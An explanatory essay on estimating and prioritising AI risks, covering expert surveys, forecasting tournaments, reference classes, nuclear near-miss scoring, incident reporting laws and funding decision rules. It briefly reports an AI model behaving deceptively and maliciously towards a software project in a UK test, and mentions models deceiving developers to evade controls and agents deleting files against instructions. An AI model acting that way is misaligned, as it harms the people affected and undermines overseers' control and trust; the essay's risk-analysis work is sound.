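Environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent) also stayed above 10 percent with pragmatic measures, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5 percent. The intervals measure how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far all such experts might be wrong. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than real-world frequencies.

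Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. People who choose to study a risk probably take it more seriously than others do, and the size of this effect may differ between risks.

All 272 experts could also name up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by power centralisation and large-scale disinformation. Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may have seemed more vivid, or that experts cared about harms the severity scale captures badly. A funder could get two different priority lists from the same survey.

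### What counts as a catastrophe

The scale covers ten kinds of harm. The supplement to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives thresholds for all of them, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Severe injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
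| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

The same severity level can cover very different outcomes. An authoritarian takeover and a loss of $100 million both count as severe. The 2011 Tohoku earthquake would count as severe by its death toll of nearly 20,000 but catastrophic by its cost of more than $300 billion. A loss of $50 billion has no level, because Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test and left a gap below it.

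A catastrophe on this scale can be the sum of many smaller harms. One expert, explaining a rating for discrimination, doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the losses below $20 billion a year. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, spread across a huge number of biased decisions about jobs, loans and insurance. Such losses would continue a documented harm, whereas an AI-assisted pandemic would be unprecedented, yet both count towards the same kind of percentage. A "10 percent chance of catastrophe" therefore does not mean a 10 percent chance of a million deaths.

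Asking separate questions would avoid the confusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer panel that answers one question about AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity and others about smaller harms and losses from cybercrime.

### Adding the risks together

If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be

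1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85

If each AI risk has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe can reach 85 percent when the risks are treated as independent, which few readers would expect. Saeri and colleagues did not assess this joint probability, and they say the outcomes are likely correlated. Some of the categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics is more a cause than an event, since a race between developers would do most of its harm through the unsafe systems they released.

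However much the catastrophes overlap, the chance of at least one cannot be smaller than the chance of the most likely one. Anyone who accepts the panel's averages must therefore accept a chance of at least 21.5 percent over five years, or nearly 5 percent a year.

The figures will be partly testable in September 2030. The chance of no catastrophe by then would be 15 percent with 18 independent risks of 10 percent each, but 78.5 percent if all the panel's risks overlapped completely. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore count against the panel's estimates only to the extent that the risks are independent. People might also disagree about whether a catastrophe had happened, particularly for harms such as the collapse of privacy.

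### Forecasting tournaments

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 participants answered similar questions with a stricter definition. They were specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting-tournament estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is at least 60 times as high as those estimates.

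Much of that gap could come from the definitions, because the tournament counted only catastrophes that killed at least about 800 million people. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* gives a rate of 0.002 a year for wars, famines and epidemics that killed at least 10 percent of humanity within a decade, and 0.08 a year, or 40 times as often, for those that killed at least 0.1 percent. If AI catastrophes followed the same pattern, the tournament estimates would rise to roughly 0.4 to 14 percent for an event that killed at least 8 million people, and higher still for one that killed at least a million. Nobody knows whether they would, but the two sets of estimates conflict less than they seem to.

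Forecasters also disagree when they use the same definition. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, quote the tournament's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, although the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

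The first results from the tournament do not support giving superforecasters more weight than specialists. Narayanan and Kapoor would do so because earlier research found that trained forecasters predict better. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, but superforecasters were worse at predicting AI progress. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7 percent probability to what AI achieved on four tests, while specialists gave 24.6 percent. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent probability to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while specialists gave 8.6 percent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which superforecasters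 also underestimated progress by the widest margin.

Someone can be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right about how much harm it will do. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks. Their accuracy so far therefore gives little reason to prefer either the pessimists or the optimists.

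The tournament's estimates, from 2022, and the Delphi panel's, from late 2025, may also be out of date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months.

### The case against using these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of human extinction from AI as an academic exercise but reject them as a basis for public policy. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification, and that a probability alone is not enough. They identify three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic and argue that none works for extinction from AI.

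One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. Motor insurers can do this because next year's accidents will resemble last year's. Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction from AI has no suitable reference class.

A probability can also come from a reliable theory. Astronomers can calculate one this way for asteroid impacts of a size nobody has seen. They have observed thousands of small impacts, can relate an asteroid's size to how often one hits the Earth, and can estimate from physics how large an impact would ruin global agriculture. No tested theory connects progress in AI to loss of control in this way.

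The remaining option is to trust forecasters who have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record at predicting elections would not make someone credible about an alien landing, and that scoring rules barely penalise forecasters for overstating the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F reports it, but G never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under the logarithmic score, a standard scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95 percent sure that F scored better.

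That number is so large mainly because almost all the forecasts in the example concern ordinary events, on which F and G agree. A test made up of rare events would need far fewer forecasts. By the rule of three, if G gave a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happened, that would be good evidence that G exaggerates. But a forecaster who passed such a test on floods and coups might still be wrong about AI, so the objection about alien landings still applies.

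Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to round up. Combining many forecasts cannot correct an error that most forecasters share.

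*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Worried people may be more likely to read about safety, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but reading about it may also give people good reasons to worry. Narayanan and Kapoor say little about why estimates might be too low, which they consider outside their scope because the people calling for restrictions rely on high estimates.

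### Choosing a reference class

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried out several reference classes for the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. Each gives an estimate for the first 50 years after such a system appears:

| Reference class | Weighted average | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% | 0.056% |
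| AI incidents so far, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and medicines | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Species that faced a new and more capable species | 6.7% | 67% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Choices within a class matter almost as much. Counting humans alone gives a rate of 67 percent, the share of very large animal genera that died out after humans arrived. Counting all four genera of great apes lowers it to 17 percent per genus, because Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other three caused. Counting all 72 primate genera lowers it to 0.9 percent.

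Inventions raise a similar problem. Freitas-Groff starts with a prior equivalent to half an extinction in one invention, so n inventions without an extinction give an estimate of

0.5/(n + 1)

Dividing the same history into seven broad categories of invention would give 6.3 percent, while dividing it into 80 separate inventions would give 0.6 percent. Freitas-Groff's own estimates for this class cover the same range.

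*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, estimates risk from catastrophes that humanity has survived. Steinhardt counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade, which implies about a 10 percent chance of another in any five years, from any cause. All 11 were wars, famines or epidemics. Steinhardt then looks for what these causes had in common. Epidemics spread by copying themselves and armies by coordinating, and AI systems can do both. This is a reason to put AI in a more dangerous class than most inventions, even though no past invention has caused such an event. It does not show how much more dangerous AI is.

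The estimated rate also depends on the period chosen. With a lower threshold of 0.1 percent of humanity, Steinhardt counts nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century but only one of each in the second half. An analyst who expects the later calm to last would start from a much lower rate than one who thinks it was temporary.

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can always answer with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. Someone who puts the risk of extinction well above 6 percent, for example, has to believe that superhuman AI is more like a new species than a new invention. That belief is easier to debate than a bare percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that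 the table doesn't give a government a particular number to act on.

### Making decisions with unreliable numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that calling a risk negligible is also a forecast, but a vaguer one. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast when they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A funder who spends nothing on a risk is in effect assuming that it is small.

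Numbers also make contradictions easier to find. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at about one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI cyberattack at 1 percent. If the attack happened, this person would raise the first figure to one in a thousand. These beliefs contradict each other, because a 1 percent chance of an event that would raise the risk to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000. Hickman doesn't mention the contradiction, but it supports the argument for giving numbers, because nobody could have found it if the person had only called the risk "negligible".

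However, numbers can make vague feelings seem precise. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who put the chance of AI ending in doom at 15 percent and called this optimistic.

A decision may not need a precise probability at all. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a programme would halve its probability p. The programme is worth its cost C if

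0.5 × p × $1 trillion > C

If the policy costs $100 million, it is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.02 percent, so forecasters whose estimates ran from 0.1 to 10 percent could all support it. If it costs $5 billion, the threshold rises to 1 percent, and whether it is worthwhile depends on which forecasters are right. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against expensive or restrictive policies, which are the ones they mainly have in mind.

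A range is more useful here than an average. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent but prefers to show the whole distribution, arguing that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

Rankings can also be right when the probabilities are badly wrong. If every Delphi expert exaggerated tenfold, dangerous capabilities would still rank above false information after correction, at 2.2 percent against 1.3. But the order is sure to hold only if the exaggeration is about the same for every risk, and different groups of Delphi experts rated different risks. If the specialists in weapons and cyberattacks exaggerated twofold and those in false information did not, correcting for this would lower the figure for weapons from 21 to 10.5 percent, below the 12.8 percent for false information. Even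 without such errors, the average severities of the top five risks are so close that their order means little. A funder could reasonably use the survey to decide which risks deserve a closer look, but not to give the top risk more money than the fourth.

A shared error matters much more when the same budget has to cover both catastrophes and documented harm. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and has a 21.5 percent chance of happening within five years, its expected loss is $4.3 billion a year, well above the loss from a type of fraud that costs $1 billion a year. If the experts overestimated that chance a hundredfold, the expected loss is $43 million a year and the fraud should come first.

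## Learning from near misses and test results

A near miss shows that part of a disaster can happen, even if none has happened in full. If analysts can work out how close each near miss came, they can estimate the disaster rate from real events and rely less on expert opinion. Suppose an industry has gone ten years without a disaster. By the rule of three, this rules out only rates above 0.3 a year. If the same ten years contained 20 near misses, each with a 1 in 100 chance of ending in disaster, the expected number of disasters was 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, or one every 50 years.

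That estimate is only as reliable as the 1 in 100 figure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has calculated such figures for reactors since 1979.

### How the nuclear regulator scores a near miss

The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme a few months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A precursor is an event that could have led to a damaged reactor core if other things had also gone wrong. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, explains that the programme could start quickly because the law already required plants to report safety failures. Inspectors work at every plant and would notice a missing report, so plants almost always comply.

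The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. Analysts screen the reports for events that might matter. For each one, they mark whatever failed that day as failed in a risk model of the plant, then calculate the chance that enough other parts would also have failed for the core to be damaged. If a part was broken but nothing else went wrong, they calculate how much it raised the risk of core damage while it was out of order. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

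In June 1985, the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio lost its main supply of feedwater, which carries away heat. An operator's mistake then cut off the emergency supply, and a relief valve failed to close properly. Operators restored the emergency supply before the core was damaged. A list of accidents would leave this event out, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that it had a 1 in 100 chance of damaging the core.

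In this calculation, equipment that worked keeps its usual chance of failing, because it might have failed on another day. Equipment similar to whatever broke gets a higher chance. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the analysts' handbook, gives the example of a plant with three backup generators. The chance of losing all three with a shared cause involved, such as poor maintenance, is normally about 0.0001. Once one generator has failed, that chance rises to 0.0039, 37 times as much. The chance that the other two would fail separately is only about 0.0007. If the other two generators pass a test afterwards, analysts may not use that result to lower the 0.0039 figure. The generators would usually pass anyway, and the calculation concerns the rare occasions when they would not.

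The programme's first report covered 1969 to 1979. Its analysts reviewed about 19,400 event reports, found 169 precursors and estimated that severe core damage occurred at a rate of 0.0023 per reactor-year, or once in about 435 reactor-years. The NRC's 1975 study, which worked from scenarios, had estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. For 1980 and 1981, the precursor estimate fell to 0.00016 per reactor-year. Sattison reports that the analysts credited more reliable systems and extra protection, but warns against reading a long-term trend into the programme's reports because its methods kept changing.

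American reactors have since run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years without another core-damage accident. The first estimate implies about ten accidents over that period, while the second gives about an even chance of none. Either reactors became much safer after Three Mile Island, or the first estimate was too high.

Near misses need to be weighted by risk as well as counted. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024. Two of them, both failures of the outside power supply, account for about 65 percent of the total risk. A regulator who only counted precursors would give those two less than 3 percent of the attention.

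The method works only for events that fit the risk model. In 1990 the programme identified 28 precursors, but set aside another 53 potentially significant events because they were impractical to analyse or the reports lacked detail. AI risk models are much less developed, and incident reports are much less detailed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that investigators need logs of what an agent did, documentation of the system, and information about the tools it used. Public databases seldom hold this material, since reporting is voluntary and the details can be sensitive. If an agent nearly deletes a hospital's files, a news report may reveal that the deletion was stopped. Only the logs are likely to show whether a safeguard worked or a technician happened to be watching, which affects the chance of a disaster next time.

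### Asking how a past event could have been worse

Precursor analysts start with a model that already contains the disaster. Gordon Woo, a catastrophe modeller, has proposed a way to look for disasters missing from the models, using "downward counterfactuals", which are thoughts about how a past event could have turned out worse. In *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events*, Woo (2019) recommends starting with a real event and changing one detail so that the loss grows by, say, 10 percent. The analyst then keeps making changes until there is no plausible way to increase the loss further. Woo suggests doing this as a group, with each person adding a step in turn.

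Woo's best-known example starts in October 1999, when, by Woo's account, an EgyptAir pilot deliberately crashed a flight from New York into the Atlantic. Woo then imagines progressively worse versions: a crash near the coast that could kill people in boats, one in Queens that could kill people on the ground, and finally one in which the pilot turns back and flies into a Manhattan skyscraper. Woo cites an account that Osama bin Laden had the same idea when he heard about the crash, almost two years before the attacks of September 2001.

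This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Woo already knew which disaster the search had to reach. The same crash could lead to hundreds of other disasters that have never happened, and the method gives no probabilities for choosing among them. A search made before the event is a fairer test. *Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* (2023) describes one from 2018, in which Woo and a colleague asked how an earthquake on Turkey's North Anatolian Fault could have spread along further stretches of the fault. In February 2023, a runaway sequence of this kind killed tens of thousands of people in Turkey, but it happened on the East Anatolian Fault, so the search had identified the type of disaster but not its location.

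People tend to skip this exercise because they judge a decision by how it turned out, a habit psychologists call outcome bias. In 2017 the Tubbs Fire killed 22 people in California. Investigators blamed a property owner's electrical equipment rather than the utility PG&E, though they held PG&E responsible for smaller fires that night. A year later, a faulty PG&E power line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85. *Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* suggests that PG&E might have prevented or limited the Camp Fire if it had treated the Tubbs Fire as a near miss and inspected its lines more thoroughly. Nobody can confirm that, but better inspections would have been sensible regardless of which fire came next.

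### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A recent case in software shows how the two methods fit together. The programming language PHP runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. The flaws could let an attacker run malicious code on a server without logging in (Tsai, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) counts them among the flaws that AI discovered.

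News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes a suspicious request that reached the security firm's decoy servers about 16 hours before the release. Amazon later dated one attempted attack to 17 October. Website owners hurried to install the update, and some took their sites offline until they could. By late October there were confirmed attacks, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no sign of mass exploitation.

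The case could have gone worse at three points. The last column of the table is conjecture.

| Point | What happened | A worse version (conjecture) |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers found the flaws and reported them | Criminals with similar AI tools find them first, and nobody is working on a fix |
| Leak | At least one attempted attack came four days before the fix | Attackers already have a reliable method and use those four days to break into thousands of sites |
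| Repair | Owners updated quickly or took sites offline | The update breaks popular websites, so many owners put it off |

The leak is the best-supported of the three, because someone tried to attack before the fix. Discovery is also plausible, since the flaws affected versions of PHP going back to 2012 and anyone could have looked for them. The only evidence for the faulty update is the general experience that rushed repairs sometimes go wrong.

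To score the event as the NRC would, an analyst would take the flaws and the leak as given and ask what else had to go wrong for a mass attack to happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers had a 20 percent chance of developing a method that worked on most servers in time and, if they did, a 25 percent chance of using it widely before most owners had responded. The chance of a mass attack would then be 5 percent. If such leaks happened twice a year, we would expect one mass attack every ten years on average.

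The first of those numbers is the most open to dispute. Irei asks whether the response was a real emergency or "mass hysteria". Mass attacks did not appear, perhaps because owners acted quickly or because the flaws were hard to exploit reliably. If the chance of a widely effective method was 1 percent instead of 20, the expected rate would be once in 200 years. OffSeq recorded attempts from only nine internet addresses in the first 48 hours, which suggests that few attackers were ready. But its decoys could not be broken into, so OffSeq could not tell whether the attempts would have worked. Security researchers could narrow the range by testing how reliably the flaws can be exploited on typical servers.

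### What a test can show

Developers and government institutes can also create near misses on purpose by testing an AI system in situations where it might do harm. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI model had acted deceptively and maliciously towards a real software project during a test that July, although no harm resulted.

A result like this shows that a failure is possible. An analyst who had left it out of a risk model, or given it a probability of zero, would have to put it in. The test cannot show how often the failure would occur in ordinary use, because testers choose situations that are likely to provoke it and may switch off safeguards. To get from one to the other, an analyst needs to know how often users create similar situations:

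failures per year = tasks per year × share of tasks like the test × failure rate in the test

Suppose a model fails in 10 percent of test runs and performs a billion tasks a year. If one task in a million resembles the test, the model will fail 100 times a year. If one in a billion does, it will fail once every ten years. Running the test more often would make the 10 percent estimate more precise, but would not reduce the thousandfold uncertainty about how often similar tasks occur. Developers could reduce that uncertainty by searching their usage logs for such tasks.

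Passing a test is limited evidence that a model is safe. If a model completes 300 independent runs without failing, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 percent on its failure rate, with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a model that performs 1,000 similar tasks a year could be expected to fail about ten times. The bound also doesn't apply to situations the testers did not try.

Tests are more reliable for comparisons. If an older model fails in 10 percent of runs and a newer one in 2 percent under the same conditions, the newer one is probably safer in that situation, however often it arises. An analyst can also treat a failed test as a precursor by assuming the model would behave the same way in a real product and asking whether the product's safeguards would have stopped it. The UK result therefore justifies spending on those safeguards and on finding out how often such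 situations arise, but it does not provide a yearly rate for ranking risks.

### Whether small incidents predict large ones

Safety managers have long hoped to prevent disasters by reducing minor accidents. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Heinrich estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. When this ratio is drawn as a triangle, with the major injury at the top, it seems to imply that a company can prevent major injuries by reducing the less serious accidents below.

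Later researchers could not check the ratio because they could not find Heinrich's original files. A more serious objection is that minor and major accidents often have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken declining injury rates for evidence that its refineries were under control. Those rates mostly reflected everyday accidents such as falls, which have little to do with explosions.

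Suppose a factory has 95 falls and five gas leaks a year, and one leak in 50 causes an explosion. It can expect an explosion every ten years. Halving the number of falls would cut total incidents by almost half without changing the risk of an explosion. To halve that risk, the factory would have to halve the leaks, which would barely change the total.

Small incidents are a good guide to large ones when both begin in the same way and the analyst can estimate how often the small ones escalate. This condition is stricter than requiring incident sizes to follow a smooth curve, like the one seismologists use to extrapolate from small earthquakes. An AI agent that deletes one user's files without permission and an agent that wipes a hospital's records may share a cause, such as a tendency to ignore instructions. Counting the smaller deletions would then help predict the hospital case, provided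 the analyst also knew how many agents had access to hospital records and how often backups failed. For an AI-assisted biological attack, the relevant small events would be attempts to get a model's help with a weapon, including those the developer blocked.

Shared causes can also make a small incident more alarming than it appears. If hospitals all use the same model, a fault that one catches in time may be present at all the others, as with the three generators.

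### Reporting rules that wait for harm

Regulators can analyse near misses only if someone reports them. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) counts only if it leads to harm such as death or injury, and a similar condition applies to loss of control over a model. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

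Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue that such rules miss the events that matter most while there is still time to act. A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon, or discover that thieves have copied the model's weights. It usually cannot see what happens next, because the harm would occur elsewhere, and the people who could see the harm do not know about the conversation or the theft. If the developer waits for confirmation, the first report may arrive after the attack.

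Gomez and colleagues find only one reporting trigger in the two laws that clearly applies without confirmed harm. Under SB 53, a developer must report a model that uses deception against the developer to get around its controls. The behaviour in the UK test would probably not qualify, because the model's deception was aimed at people outside the company. Neither law appears to cover the PHP flaws unless an AI system causes someone a listed kind of harm.

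Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, whether or not it has spread. Gomez and colleagues propose the same rule for three kinds of AI event: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control. They would also count related incidents together, as EU rules for banks already do with computer failures. Otherwise many small harms can go unreported because none is serious enough on its own.

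The researchers tested their rules on ten cases. In one, security researchers broke into the database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes and obtained 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm resulted, but the near-miss rule produced an alert. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India was dropped at the first step because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. So even a rule designed for near misses can overlook one when investigators do not yet know the cause. Ten cases, which the researchers chose and judged themselves, can reveal such gaps but not show how common they are.

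Wider reporting would require companies to prepare more reports, most of which would turn out to be unimportant, and regulators would need staff to read them. The NRC's experience suggests this is manageable, since its first screening removed 141 of 165 reports in 2024. But the NRC deals with fewer than 100 reactors and can send its own inspectors to check. An AI regulator would depend more on developers, who may fear lawsuits if they report a near miss. Aviation investigators reduce a similar fear by looking for causes without assigning blame. The regulator could offer the same protection for prompt reports and reserve penalties for developers who conceal what they found.

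## Drawing up one list of priorities

Incident counts, simulated losses, expert estimates and near misses all have to feed into decisions about one budget. A regulator or funder can combine them in six steps:

1. Keep recorded and unprecedented harms on separate lists, with a different standard of evidence for each.
2. Express every entry as a range of yearly losses.
3. Estimate how much of each loss an extra unit of spending would prevent.
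4. Rank programmes by what they prevent, not risks by their size.
5. Reserve a minimum share of the budget for each list.
6. Fix the dates and events that will trigger a review.

### Two standards of evidence

A harm belongs on the recorded list if anyone can look up the cases. Its entry should give the number of cases, the losses and a correction for under-reporting. An unprecedented harm has no cases to look up, so it can only go on the second list. To keep out scenarios that are merely frightening, each entry there should have a written explanation of how today's conditions could lead to the loss, a range for its yearly frequency, and evidence for at least one step, such as a test result or a near miss.

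Some harms belong on both lists. For example, records cover routine cyberattacks but provide little evidence about the largest possible ones. A funder could put attacks that cost less than $1 billion on the recorded list and larger ones on the other, so that no loss counts twice.

Neither list needs a complete ranking. In pilot tests for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts found it artificial to rank risks beyond the top few. For a funder, the exact order matters only near the point where the money runs out.

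### What an extra $10 million would prevent

Consider two hypothetical harms. Harm A is a type of fraud that costs $1 billion a year, and a $10 million programme would cut it by 5 percent, saving $50 million. Harm B is a catastrophe that has never happened and would cost $500 billion. Analysts put its yearly probability, p, between 0.1 and 2 percent. A $10 million programme would cut that probability by 1 percent of its value, for example from 1 percent to 0.99 percent. The expected saving is

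0.01 × p × $500 billion = p × $5 billion

| Yearly probability of B | Expected annual loss from B | Saved by $10 million on B | Saved by $10 million on A | Better programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.5 billion | $5 million | $50 million | A |
| 0.2% | $1 billion | $10 million | $50 million | A |
| 0.5% | $2.5 billion | $25 million | $50 million | A |
| 1% | $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million | Equal |
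| 2% | $10 billion | $100 million | $50 million | B |

The money does more good against A until p reaches 1 percent, but a funder who ranked by size of risk would put B first whenever p was above 0.2 percent. At 0.5 percent, B is two and a half times as large as A, but $10 million spent on B prevents half as much harm as the same amount spent on A. At the lowest p in the range, the programme against B saves less than it costs.

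The order also depends on how the funder weights the values in the range. If every value of p between 0.1 and 2 percent is equally likely, the average is 1.05 percent and B comes first, with an expected saving of $52.5 million. If p is equally likely to fall within any doubling, such as 0.1 to 0.2 percent or 0.5 to 1 percent, the average is 0.63 percent. B's expected saving is then only about $32 million, and A comes first.

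Each additional dollar usually saves less as a programme grows. Suppose p is 0.8 percent, so the first $10 million spent on B saves $40 million, and suppose a second $10 million spent on A would save only $30 million. A funder with $20 million should then pay for one programme of each kind.

### Research worth paying for

Research has value for this decision only if it could change what the funder does. If every value of p in the range is equally likely, a funder with no further information chooses B and saves $52.5 million on average. If a study revealed p first, the funder would choose A when p was below 1 percent and B when it was above. The average saving would rise to $63.2 million, so the study would be worth up to $10.7 million. If p is instead equally likely to fall in any interval in the range that runs from one value to its double, the study would be worth up to $5.1 million.

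Those figures are for a single $10 million grant. A result that guided ten such grants would be worth up to ten times as much, and a study that left some doubt would be worth less.

A study that showed only that p is below 1 percent would be enough to put A first. More precise fraud figures would seldom change the order. If fraud cost between $0.9 billion and $1.1 billion a year, the order would be in doubt only when p was between 0.9 and 1.1 percent.

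The effectiveness of the programme against B matters as much as p, because the two multiply. If the programme cut p by only 0.5 percent of its value, B would match A only if p were at the very top of its range. Red teams can test a safeguard now, but nobody can observe p directly, so testing the safeguard may be a better use of money than trying to refine the estimate of p.

### Four decision rules

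Economists usually compare expected losses, as the table does. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies this approach to human extinction. In a rough version of the calculation, the share of national income worth spending is about

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The first number means that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its value. The others are a 1 percent chance of extinction over two decades and the value of an average American's remaining life, 180 times a year's consumption. In Jones's full model, optimal spending under the baseline assumptions is 15.8 percent of national income a year for a decade. The weakest input is the effect of spending, which Jones assumes because nobody has measured it.

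The ordinary method of judging projects one at a time also fails for spending on that scale. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show this in *Averting Catastrophes* for projects large enough to affect the whole economy. In their example, two catastrophes would each halve future consumption, and averting either one costs 35 percent of consumption. People would give up 40 percent to avert one, so each project looks worthwhile on its own. But they would give up only 60 percent to avert both, because each sacrifice makes the next more painful. They do best by averting only one. The ordinary method still works for a few $10 million programmes.

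Banks and insurers often look at bad years instead of the average. Value at risk at the 95 percent level is the loss exceeded in only one year out of 20. Like the 100-year loss in hurricane insurance, it doesn't reflect how large the rarer losses are, so it leaves out Harm B, which happens in at most 2 percent of years. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, consider tail value at risk a much better measure of extreme losses.

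Even the better measure gives strange results when it is used to rank programmes. If p is 0.1 percent, Harm B occurs in a tenth of the worst 1 percent of years and adds $50 billion to the average loss across that 1 percent. The programme against B lowers that average by $500 million, and the programme against A lowers it by $50 million. The funder would therefore choose the programme against B, although it costs twice what it saves. If p is 2 percent, B occurs in all of the worst 1 percent of years, and still does after the programme cuts p to 1.98 percent. The programme therefore leaves the average loss unchanged. The funder would then choose the programme against A, even though B is more likely than in the first case. Tail measures are better suited to deciding how much capital an insurer needs.

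Regulators of dangerous industries often set a limit on how likely a disaster may be. If the limit for Harm B were 0.2 percent a year, B would come first whenever p exceeded that limit, no matter how much fraud cost. Aviation regulators also use the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company keeps adding safeguards until the cost of adding more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. MIT says most established frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is about 2.1 percent a year, just above the top of B's range.

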